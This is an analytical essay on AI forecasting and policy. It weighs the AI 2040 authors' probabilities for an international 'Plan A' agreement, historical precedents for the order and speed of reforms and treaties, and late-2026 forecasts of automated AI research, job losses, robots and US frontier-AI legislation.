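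The 3–15% comes from *Comparing Possible Plans*, Eli Lifland's supplement to *AI 2040*. As Hamamoto explains, it is the range of estimates from five of the scenario's six authors, so it measures their disagreement and is not a margin of error. The 48% presumably comes from *Deal Decline*, another supplement on the AI Futures Project's site. It applies only if there is an agreement.

The 5–20% from 80,000 Hours is for "Plan A (or something like it)", and that wording is the most likely explanation for the higher range. A version that began with American regulation, or one that left out the data centres in Mongolia and Canada, might count as something like Plan A, and a broader event is at least as likely as any narrower one it includes. The authors' views may also have shifted. According to Lawfare's introduction to its August interview, Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely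 policymakers were to adopt the plan.

| Probability | Event | Assumption | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–15% | Plan A happens | None | Five authors |
| 5–20% | Plan A or something like it happens | None | The authors, as summarised by 80,000 Hours |
| 72% | Humanity avoids a takeover by misaligned AI | An attempt at Plan A from early 2029 | Lifland |
| 70–81% | The same | Plan A | Individual authors |
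| 42% | A great future | An attempt at Plan A from early 2029 | Lifland |
| About 15% | Total catastrophe | Plan A | Kokotajlo |
| About 48% | The agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years | There is an agreement | The team, as cited by Friedman |

The figures for catastrophe and takeover may be compatible, even though a 70–81% chance of avoiding takeover leaves a 19–30% chance of one. A takeover might fall short of total catastrophe, and an attempt at Plan A might go worse than the plan itself. Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact numbers but confident that Plan A is much better than the alternatives of racing or slowing down less.

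Lifland's estimate covers an attempt at Plan A however well or badly it is carried out, so the 42% should already include attempts in which the agreement fails. Multiplying it by the 52% chance that the agreement survives its first ten years, which gives 22%, would therefore probably count the same danger twice. A failure in the ninth year would also come after nine years of safety research, and would leave the world in a very different position from never having had an agreement.

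If the risk of failure is the same every year, a 48% risk over ten years is about 6.3% a year. The agreement would then have about a 68% chance of lasting the six years from 2029 to the halt in 2035, and slightly less than an even chance of lasting until 2040. These figures are rough because the risk would probably change with each new president and with the amount of compute in the world.

### What follows from a low probability

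A 3–15% chance would be a serious objection to Plan A as a prediction. The five authors think Plan D, the race, is the most likely path, with estimates from 25% (Lifland) to 50% (Larsen), partly because it doesn't need a president to propose anything or a rival to accept. Any plan that depends on several deliberate choices starts out less likely than carrying on as before.

The case for recommending a plan depends more on what would happen if governments tried it than on how likely they are to try it. Lifland gives a great future a 42% chance under Plan A and a 10% chance under Plan D. On those figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of a great future by 0.32 percentage points, whether the probability of Plan A was 3% or 15% to begin with.

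Those conditional figures may overstate how much Plan A itself helps, because a government willing to adopt it is probably more careful than one that races, and might have done fairly well with a different plan too. Kokotajlo and his coauthor Ryan Greenblatt also disagree about how bad the race would be. Kokotajlo gives humanity a 10% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, while Greenblatt gives it 55%. Since all the individual estimates for Plan A fall between 70% and 81%, Plan A adds at least 60 points by Kokotajlo's estimates and at most 26 by Greenblatt's.

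A low probability matters more when people decide how to spend their time, because work that improves a likely but mediocre future can achieve more than work on an excellent but improbable one. Greenblatt (2025) compared an earlier set of similarly lettered plans and put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, with strong international cooperation, and at 75% under Plan E, with almost no effort on safety. Greenblatt still concluded that most effort should go to Plan C, in which a company has a few months' lead to use for safety, and Plan D, in which only a small team works on it.

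It matters most when pursuing a plan would damage the fallback. Alexander makes this argument against urging companies and countries to stop AI development unilaterally, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander supports a global pause but doesn't expect one. He argues that if the cautious companies and researchers stop on their own and the race continues, the people still building superintelligence will be those least worried about it.

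Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and a 42% chance of success if it does, while the fallback succeeds 15% of the time. The overall chance of success is 17.7%. Now suppose a campaign raises the chance of Plan A to 12% but lowers the fallback's success rate to 14%. The total falls to 17.4%, so the campaign does slight harm. If Plan A had started at 50% and the campaign had raised it to 52%, the total would have risen slightly, from 28.5% to 28.6%. (The numbers for the fallback and the campaign are invented.)

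Unlike Alexander, Mowshowitz thinks people who resign from AI companies while raising the alarm obviously help. The two could settle part of this dispute by estimating how much such resignations weaken the fallback. Someone who thinks the fallback is almost hopeless has little to lose by weakening it, even if Plan A remains unlikely.

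## What does history show about the order and speed of large changes?

A forecaster with little direct evidence about a step can start from a base rate, which is how often or how fast comparable events have happened before. Base rates for durations are fairly easy to find, because laws, treaties and factories leave dated records. Evidence about order is much harder to find, because countries rarely attempt large reforms, their circumstances differ, and nobody can repeat a reform with the steps reversed.

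### China and the Soviet Union

China and the Soviet Union are the usual examples. China's leaders began economic reform in December 1978 without giving up the Communist Party's control. They let farming households manage their own plots and sell what they grew beyond a quota, and by 1984 nearly all households did. They opened four coastal zones to foreign investors in 1980 and later allowed state factories to sell anything above their planned output at market prices. When protesters demanded political change in 1989, the army crushed the protests. Economic reform stalled, then sped up in 1992.

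Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985, relaxed censorship from 1986, held partly competitive elections in March 1989 and gave up the party's legal monopoly on power a year later. The state still set most prices when the country broke up in December 1991, and Russia freed them the following month. Russia's output fell by roughly 40% during the 1990s, while China's economy grew by around 10% a year.

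The obvious lesson is to reform the economy first and open up politics later, if at all. But two cases can't support it, because the countries differed in much more than the order of their reforms:

- About 70% of Chinese workers were in farming in 1978, compared with about a fifth of Soviet workers in the 1980s. China could staff new industries with people leaving the land, while the Soviet Union had to shrink or convert old ones.
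- The price of oil, a major Soviet export, collapsed in 1986.
- The Soviet Union consisted of 15 republics, several of which wanted independence.

Any of these could explain part of the difference in results. The Soviet order was also less clear-cut than the summary suggests, since laws of 1987 and 1988 gave state enterprises more freedom and legalised private cooperatives before the competitive elections. Gorbachev also had a reason to open up politics early, because party officials had stifled previous economic reforms and he hoped public criticism would weaken their resistance. If they would have stifled new reforms too, he could not really have followed the Chinese order.

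Other countries have also grown after reforming in different orders, so their histories don't show whether political or economic reform should come first. Vietnam began reforming its economy in 1986 under Communist Party control and grew quickly, as China had. Poland held partly free elections in June 1989, lifted controls on most prices in January 1990, and was growing again by 1992.

### Reform in stages or all at once

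Poland also moved much faster than China, and economists disagreed about whether that was wise. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a government choosing the speed and order of large reforms when nobody knows beforehand how well they will work or who will gain. In the model, gradual packages may be easier to start, partly because people can try one reform before committing to the rest.

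Suppose voters think a full package is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 12, and that undoing it would cost even more than living with it. On average they expect to lose 1, so they reject it. Now suppose the government can first try one part, at a cost of 1, and the trial will show whether the rest would work. If it would, voters go ahead and end up with 9. If it wouldn't, they pay another 1 to undo the trial and end up with −2. The average is 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, so they agree to start. (The numbers are invented.)

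This depends on the trial being informative. Freeing the price of bread shows little about free markets if a state monopoly still bakes all the bread. When reforms work only in combination, there is a good case for adopting them together.

Dewatripont and Roland also recommend starting with reforms that create supporters for later ones, as Germany's solar subsidies did. In an earlier version of the paper (1993), they argue that gradual reform may end up harder to reverse than a sudden package, because investors who doubt that the package will last may delay investing. A reform that is easy to abandon during its trial could therefore become difficult to reverse once firms have invested in response to it.

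Advocates of rapid reform and gradualists both want their reforms to last. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* explains that the former rely on speed to constrain the next government, while gradualists rely on the supporters they gain at each stage. A new government may have only a year or two of goodwill, and a slow reform gives opponents time to organise. Slow reform can also create groups that profit from leaving it unfinished. In China in the 1980s, some officials bought goods at the low planned price and resold them at the market price, and anger about this contributed to the 1989 protests.

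In practice most reforms mix the two. Poland freed most prices at once but took years to privatise its large state firms.

Some AI policies are easier to test than others. A government could cap the share of compute that companies use for research, watch what happens for a year, and drop the cap if it achieved nothing. A pause that works only if a rival also pauses is harder to test, because a country that pauses alone learns little about how a joint pause would go.

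### Must institutions come before elections?

Political scientists have had a similar argument about democracy. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder think countries should, where possible, build a working bureaucracy and the basis of a legal system before holding mass competitive elections. Their advice in *Prone to Violence* is to "be patient and get the sequence right".

Carothers (2007), in *How Democracies Emerge*, used the term "sequencing fallacy" for the view that countries should build strong institutions before they democratize. The main objection is that autocrats have little reason to create impartial courts or a civil service with its own authority, because both would limit their power. The desire for economic growth doesn't change this, since an economy can grow without much progress toward the rule of law. A country that waits for these institutions before democratizing may therefore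 wait indefinitely.

Carothers accepts that a democratising country needs a state with some minimum capacity and a monopoly of force. Other conditions, such as wealth or experience of political pluralism, make democracy easier but are not required. Where conditions are bad, Carothers recommends introducing political competition gradually, for example by allowing independent media and holding local elections.

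Mansfield and Snyder (2007), in *Exchange*, replied that countries taking their first steps toward elections are especially prone to civil and international war, while those with coherent institutions have often democratised peacefully. They added that early elections can mobilise illiberal forces that remain strong enough to block democracy later. In *The Debate on “Sequencing”* (2007), Carothers answered that they had misdescribed his argument, which was for gradual reform and against indefinite delay. Francis Fukuyama pointed to the tension between building a state, which is often violent, and creating liberal institutions. Sheri Berman argued that democracy needs no particular order, because today's successful democracies each took their own, often turbulent, path.

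Both sides could be right. Elections without institutions may be dangerous, and the people who rule before elections may still refuse to build institutions. Scenario writers face the same difficulty whenever a prerequisite depends on people who would lose from it. If an AI treaty requires a strong inspection agency, for instance, the writer has to show both that the agency must come first and that somebody in power before the treaty would want to create it.

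### Inferring an order from hundreds of cases

Researchers at Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, have looked for typical orders of change in data on most of the world's countries. V-Dem asks experts to rate many aspects of democracy for each country and year, such as how common vote buying is. *Sequential Requisites Analysis* (Lindenfors, Krusell and Lindberg, 2016) adapts a method that biologists use to reconstruct the order of evolutionary changes.

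Edgell, Boese and colleagues (2021), in *The Institutional Order of Liberalization*, used a related method on 371 periods between 1900 and 2019 in which an autocracy became substantially freer. Of these, 145 ended in democracy. The method has four steps:

1. Put 24 indicators on the same scale from 0 to 4, and merge consecutive years in which nothing changed.
2. Compare every pair of indicators, 276 pairs in all. One indicator dominates another if its rating is higher in more than half of the observations.
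3. Infer that the dominant indicator usually improved earlier, because ratings generally rise during these periods.
4. Give each indicator a score, which is the number of indicators that dominate it minus the number it dominates. A low score means that it tends to improve early.

Voting rights, multiparty elections and freedom for opposition parties tended to come early, while reductions in vote buying and harassment of journalists came late. The order was much the same whether or not democracy followed.

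The largest exception was the capacity of the body that runs elections, which improved relatively earlier in the cases where democracy followed. In those cases, five indicators dominated it and it dominated three, for a score of 2. In the other cases, 14 indicators dominated it and it dominated none, for a score of 14. A government that already intends to hold honest elections is more likely to fund an election commission, so this pattern doesn't show that funding one early produces democracy. Lindenfors and colleagues also prefer to describe historical paths rather than infer causes.

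*Chains in episodes of democratization* (Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2026) traces longer sequences in 377 periods of democratization, using the change in each indicator since the period began. In Bahrain from 2000, for example, the media first became more critical of the government, then censorship eased, and later civil society organisations gained more freedom. Across all periods, freedom of association came first in 31% of the sequences, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

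Sequences from successful and failed periods again looked alike, and Morrison and colleagues conclude that outside factors probably matter more than the order. But their main results group 47 indicators into seven categories, so they could miss an advantage specific to election commissions, which are only one part of the clean elections category.

Freedom of association tended to come early both in the periods that succeeded and in the roughly 62% that failed. Someone who had studied only the successes might have concluded that its early arrival contributed to success.

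### How long large changes have taken

Durations depend on the start and end points chosen, so the table states both. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated the average adoption lag from data on 15 technologies in 166 countries. The factory dates combine figures from David (1990) and Devine (1983), and the aircraft figures come from the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944*.

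| Change | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country adopts a new technology | Invention | First adoption in that country | 45 years on average |
| Electric motors in American factories | First use, about 1884 | Half of the power driving machinery, about 1919 | About 35 years |
| American military aircraft | President asks for capacity to build 50,000, May 1940 | 96,359 built in 1944 | 4½ years |
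| Covid vaccine | Publication of the virus's genome, January 2020 | Emergency authorisation after large trials, December 2020 | 11 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 3¼ years |

The adoption lag covers only the delay before a country starts using a technology, and spreading through the economy takes more time. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the estimates to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, with wide variation. Countries took an average of 49 years to adopt electricity, 14 to adopt personal computers, 6 to adopt the internet and 2 to adopt 4G mobile networks. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, so not all recent technologies were adopted quickly.

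Fink and colleagues fitted a trend in which the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 62 years. Even after adopting the technologies, developing economies used them on average about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although they used 4G more intensively.

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899, David reports, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the factory around the work, which often required a new building. Output per unit of labour and capital in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919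 and 1929.

War production rose much faster. In 1944 American factories built planes at six times the average monthly rate of the 18 months before 1942. *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996) gives an even larger increase for tanks, from 309 in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943.

Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, nevertheless rejects the idea of a production miracle. The United States had plentiful raw materials, skilled workers, good transport and two oceans that kept bombers away from its factories. Its government also took almost four years to organise itself, from setting up the first agency to study mobilisation in August 1939 to setting up the final supervising agency in May 1943. According to Tassava, many executives resisted switching to military goods because they feared losing customers to companies that didn't switch.

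### From first talks to a working treaty

Treaty-making has at least two possible endpoints, because governments usually sign a treaty first and become bound only when it enters into force. The table starts with the first formal talks or drafts.

| Agreement | Talks or drafts | Signature | Entry into force | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | Still in force |
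| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | December 2009 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Still in force |
| START II | 1992 | January 1993 | Never | |
| SORT | Early 2002 | May 2002 | June 2003 | Replaced in February 2011 |
| New START | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | February 2026 |

The starting dates make some of these treaties look faster than they were. Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and counting from then, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took 12 years. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases called CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, more than 14 years before the Montreal Protocol took effect.

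START I, START II, SORT and New START limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. START I took nine years to negotiate. It then took more than three years to enter into force, partly because the Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it. New START took less than two years from the start of negotiations to entry into force. START I had made it easier to negotiate by giving negotiators 15 years of inspections and data exchanges to draw on. SORT was quicker still, but it had no inspection system of its own.

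A treaty can also stop working before it ends. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia failed to resume New START inspections after a pause for Covid, then suspended its participation in February 2023. Both countries said they would respect the limits on weapons, but neither could fully check that the other was doing so. A scenario should therefore date the end of verification separately from the end of the treaty, which may come years later.

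*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) studies the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified an agreement. It uses a database of 128 arms control agreements made since 1817, held by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, and in many countries it needs a vote in the legislature. The paper cites recent United Nations figures showing that 25 of the 143 signatories of the Arms Trade Treaty, or about 17%, have yet to ratify it. For the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 21 of 95 signatories, or 22%, have yet to do so.

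Treaties with more demanding verification had, if anything, slightly smaller ratification gaps. Dispute procedures and the number of parties didn't explain the gaps either. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of strict inspections in an AI treaty, but governments may refuse to sign a treaty whose inspections they dislike, and that treaty would then have no ratification gap to measure.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the more likely explanation. In the United States, ratifying a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided that vote because its negotiators made it a political agreement. It took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew in 2018. An AI agreement could also save time by avoiding a Senate vote, but it could be just as easy to leave.

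The international AI declarations made at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 are not binding. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also cite an assessment that found average compliance of only 53% with the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House. These examples suggest that scenario writers should not treat a summit declaration as evidence that binding rules are close.

Verified arms control agreements are rarer than the famous examples imply. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 40% of the 128 agreements they studied have no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so the average of 0.85 a year doesn't represent either decade. A forecaster would do better to ask whether relations between the United States and China look more like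 those of 1991 or those of 2005. Wan and colleagues think the favourable conditions of the 1990s have gone.

### What the fast cases share

In both American war production after 1941 and the development of Covid vaccines, almost everyone agreed that there was an emergency. The necessary technology and institutions largely existed, including car factories that could make tanks and years of research on coronaviruses and mRNA vaccines. A government with plenty of money could also make the main decisions. American officials paid for vaccine factories before the trials had finished, so that production didn't have to wait for the results.

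The search for an HIV vaccine shows that urgency and money are not always enough to produce a technology quickly. In April 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments with capable research institutions spent heavily, but four decades later no country had licensed one. The virus mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells, and researchers had no method that could overcome this.

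The Montreal Protocol fits the pattern less easily. Governments negotiated it in nine months, although scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole in the ozone layer, substitutes for many uses of CFCs were not yet on sale, and dozens of countries had to decide for themselves. It helped that the protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned this into a phase-out. It also helped that only a few companies made most of the CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits and could hope to sell the substitutes.

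The treaty banning cluster munitions also had no single main decision-maker. A group of states began the negotiations in 2007 after talks that required consensus had stalled. Wan and colleagues explain that participants committed to the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline and allowed voting, so no single state could block the result. They finished on time, and more than 100 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

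These cases suggest that having a single decision-maker matters less than having no one who is both able and determined to block the change. War production met that condition once the government could direct industry. The Montreal Protocol met it by offering the main producers terms they could accept, and the cluster munitions treaty met it by going ahead without the main military powers. A treaty on superintelligence could not leave out the United States or China, so the Montreal Protocol is the more relevant precedent. Such a treaty would need to leave leading AI companies something they could sell within its limits, as CFC producers could sell substitutes.

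### The failures that are missing from the record

People remember fast cases because they succeeded, and many datasets have the same bias toward successes. The Uppsala database contains only agreements that governments concluded, so it leaves out negotiations that collapsed, such as the talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which ended in 2001. The 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy also never became an agreement.

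Suppose governments start ten negotiations. Four produce a treaty, after three years on average, and six never do. A new negotiation then has an estimated 40% chance of producing a treaty, and a smaller chance of producing one within three years. A forecaster who looks only at the four treaties will instead expect the new negotiation to produce one in three years.

A signed treaty may still never enter into force, as happened with START II. Three of the four American–Russian treaties in the table did enter into force. Four treaties between the same two countries are too few for a reliable base rate, but 75% is a more sensible starting point than assuming, as scenarios often do, that a treaty is certain to take effect once leaders have signed it.

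For the technology figures, Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that are now in wide use, so inventions that never caught on don't lengthen the average. The figures also can't yet include slow adoption of recent technologies. The data end in 2023 and 4G dates from 2009, so no country in the sample could have taken more than 14 years to adopt it. Some of the apparent acceleration is probably real, since mobile networks did spread quickly, but its size is uncertain.

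### Could AI shorten these durations?

How much AI can speed up a large change depends on which steps take up the time. Suppose a change normally takes T years, and AI can do the work that fills a share s of that time k times faster. The change then takes T × (1 − s + s/k) years. If T is five years, s is 40% and k is 10, the change takes 3.2 years, and it would still take at least three years however fast the AI was.

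For the Covid vaccines, s was tiny if it includes only design. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Instant design would have saved less than 1% of that time. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest. AI might help to recruit volunteers or plan factories, but researchers would still have to wait until enough people in a trial had fallen ill to compare the groups.

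Diplomacy also limits how much time AI can save. AI could have drafted START I in an afternoon, but the United States and the Soviet Union would still have disagreed about missile defence, and the Soviet Union would still have dissolved before ratifying the treaty. AI could save more time when a treaty depends on missing technology. If an AI treaty requires reliable verification equipment that doesn't exist yet, faster research could bring the treaty forward by years.

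Adoption is harder to judge. Extending the trend from Fink and colleagues to a technology invented in 2022 gives an adoption lag of about eight years. Their trend for inventions since 1990 alone gives about a year and a half, but it rests on three generations of mobile networks. People may well start using AI that arrives through existing phones and computers about as soon as they started using those networks. Changing how organisations work is more like electrification, the comparison *AI as Normal Technology* relies on. Even if AI could redesign the work, organisations would still have to wait for buildings and permits.

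Faster AI progress can also lengthen a political step by changing what it has to cover. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, in the middle of the negotiations, and legislators had to work out rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had hardly addressed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that dozens of firms asked for a delay in 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems.

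AI could change the order of events by speeding up some steps more than others. Suppose that without AI's help, a treaty would take three years and automating AI research would take four. If AI doubles the speed of the research, automation takes two years. If AI can do a fifth of the work on the treaty ten times faster, the treaty takes 3 × (0.8 + 0.02) years, or about two and a half. The treaty then arrives about six months after the automation it was meant to precede.

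## Which steps do forecasters expect in the next few years?

Forecasters can start from how long past changes took, but they also have newer evidence about AI, some of it only a month old. Seven steps recur in AI scenarios: the automation of AI research, large job losses, an economy run largely by robots, a binding American law on frontier AI (the most capable models), working verification technology, a verified agreement between the United States and China, and a general income payment funded by AI. There are many dated estimates for the first step but almost none for several of the others, because most of the methods that Sarma and colleagues review forecast capability and few forecast social change.

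Small differences in a question can also change the answer greatly. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even for a single milestone, rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

One of the main sources is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how easily readers can misread its results. LEAP had asked what share of its panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, but its report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A respondent could answer 20% because they were certain that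 20% of the panel would say so, or because they saw a 20% chance that everyone would. LEAP later corrected the wording.

### Automation of AI research

The newest forecasts predict some of the fastest progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

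Their main reason was a report published five days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR investigated Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. People still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant.

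The speedup was 1.9 on Anthropic's benchmark index. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Either the model was badly off or METR's estimate is too high.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's doubts about the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look faster. Employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considers those answers very weak evidence. But METR's figure could prove too low in the future if AI takes over more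 of the research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the decision in a statement, arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Mowshowitz also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

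Lifland and colleagues projected the trend forward in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the group's main model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027, although adding a second condition, based on the pace in May, makes the median later.

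The results are fairly close, but several of the methods rely on data from the same company. Agreement between methods has also misled the group before. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because three methods of forecasting automated coding gave nearly the same date. But the METR report then contained results that the model had not predicted.

The group's forecast dates have moved later and then earlier within a year. In January, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034, about three years later than before. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Scenario writers who use the November dates will probably have to revise them.

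Other forecasters are less confident about 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028.

LEAP's experts expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The survey question was whether, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system would have to be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

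The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, they put the chance of its happening by 2039 at 25% and by 2050 at 50%, which makes the overall chances roughly 20% and 40%. LEAP's conditions about price, sale and agreement would delay the date somewhat. But the white-collar AI that Lifland and colleagues describe has to beat top experts, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Most of the gap must therefore come from different expectations about progress.

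LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate capability. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In an earlier survey, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon afterwards. A reader cautioned in a comment that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

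These misses are a good reason to move LEAP's capability dates earlier, but a weak reason to do the same with its forecasts about employment or government, because faster AI may affect those areas only after a delay or not at all.

### Job losses and output

The 35–65% estimate from Lifland and colleagues isn't a forecast of unemployment by 2028, because an AI that can do every office job does not immediately put anybody out of work.

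LEAP's survey of November and December 2025 covered a narrower measure of employment, the share of the top 15 technology companies' new hires who have no more than a year's experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023 but had since fallen to 7%. The median expert expected it to stay near 7% through 2040, while superforecasters expected a recovery to 10%. Some panelists blamed AI for the low share, and others blamed the wider economy. On this forecast, young people would find it persistently harder to start a career in technology, which is a much smaller change than mass unemployment.

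American productivity data show no large replacement of workers so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI had eliminated 5% of all working hours in a year while output grew by 2.5%, output per hour would have risen by about 8% (1.025 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.079). No such rise has occurred across the economy, although individual occupations may have shrunk while others grew.

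Total output is growing faster. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) reports this growth as an annual rate and attributes the government's upward revision partly to business investment in AI. Building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them productively, so this growth is poor evidence that AI has transformed the rest of the economy.

The division of income is more suggestive. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that 2026 may be the first year this share has been below half since records began in 1929. Many scenarios imply a fall like this early on. However, it could also come from high profits that have little to do with replacing workers, and the figure alone isn't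 enough to distinguish the two causes.

### Cheap robots and a robot economy

As of July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put a 74% chance on a general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks by video being commercially available for under $20,000 before 2030.

A single product at that price would satisfy the question, even if it was slow or sold badly, but an economy run largely by robots would need enormous numbers of them. One forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which tracks expected changes in manual employment, notes that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. At one robot per job and $20,000 each, they would cost $140 billion, which large companies could afford if the robots worked. Making robots capable enough, and producing enough of them, is harder. Another forecaster on the same page describes humanoid robots as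 experimental, with high energy use, limited speed and immature dexterity.

Investors put about $3 billion into humanoid robots in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. State of AI had predicted that investment would trail off as companies failed to find buyers. It thinks its doubts about deployment may still prove right, but that it was wrong to assume they would restrain investors. Investment can therefore rise well before robots are useful, so a scenario writer shouldn't treat such a rise as the start of a robot economy.

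### A binding American law

The closest question LEAP asked, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, was when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The chance of a new American statute could be much lower, because a restriction by any of the three governments would count and none would necessarily need new legislation. Some forecasters thought the EU would act first, under powers in the AI Act that took effect in August.

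On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the directive didn't meet LEAP's condition. But it shows that an administration can use its existing powers to act against a model before Congress has agreed on anything.

As of 4 December, Congress had three major proposals before it and had passed none of them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in strength:

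- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

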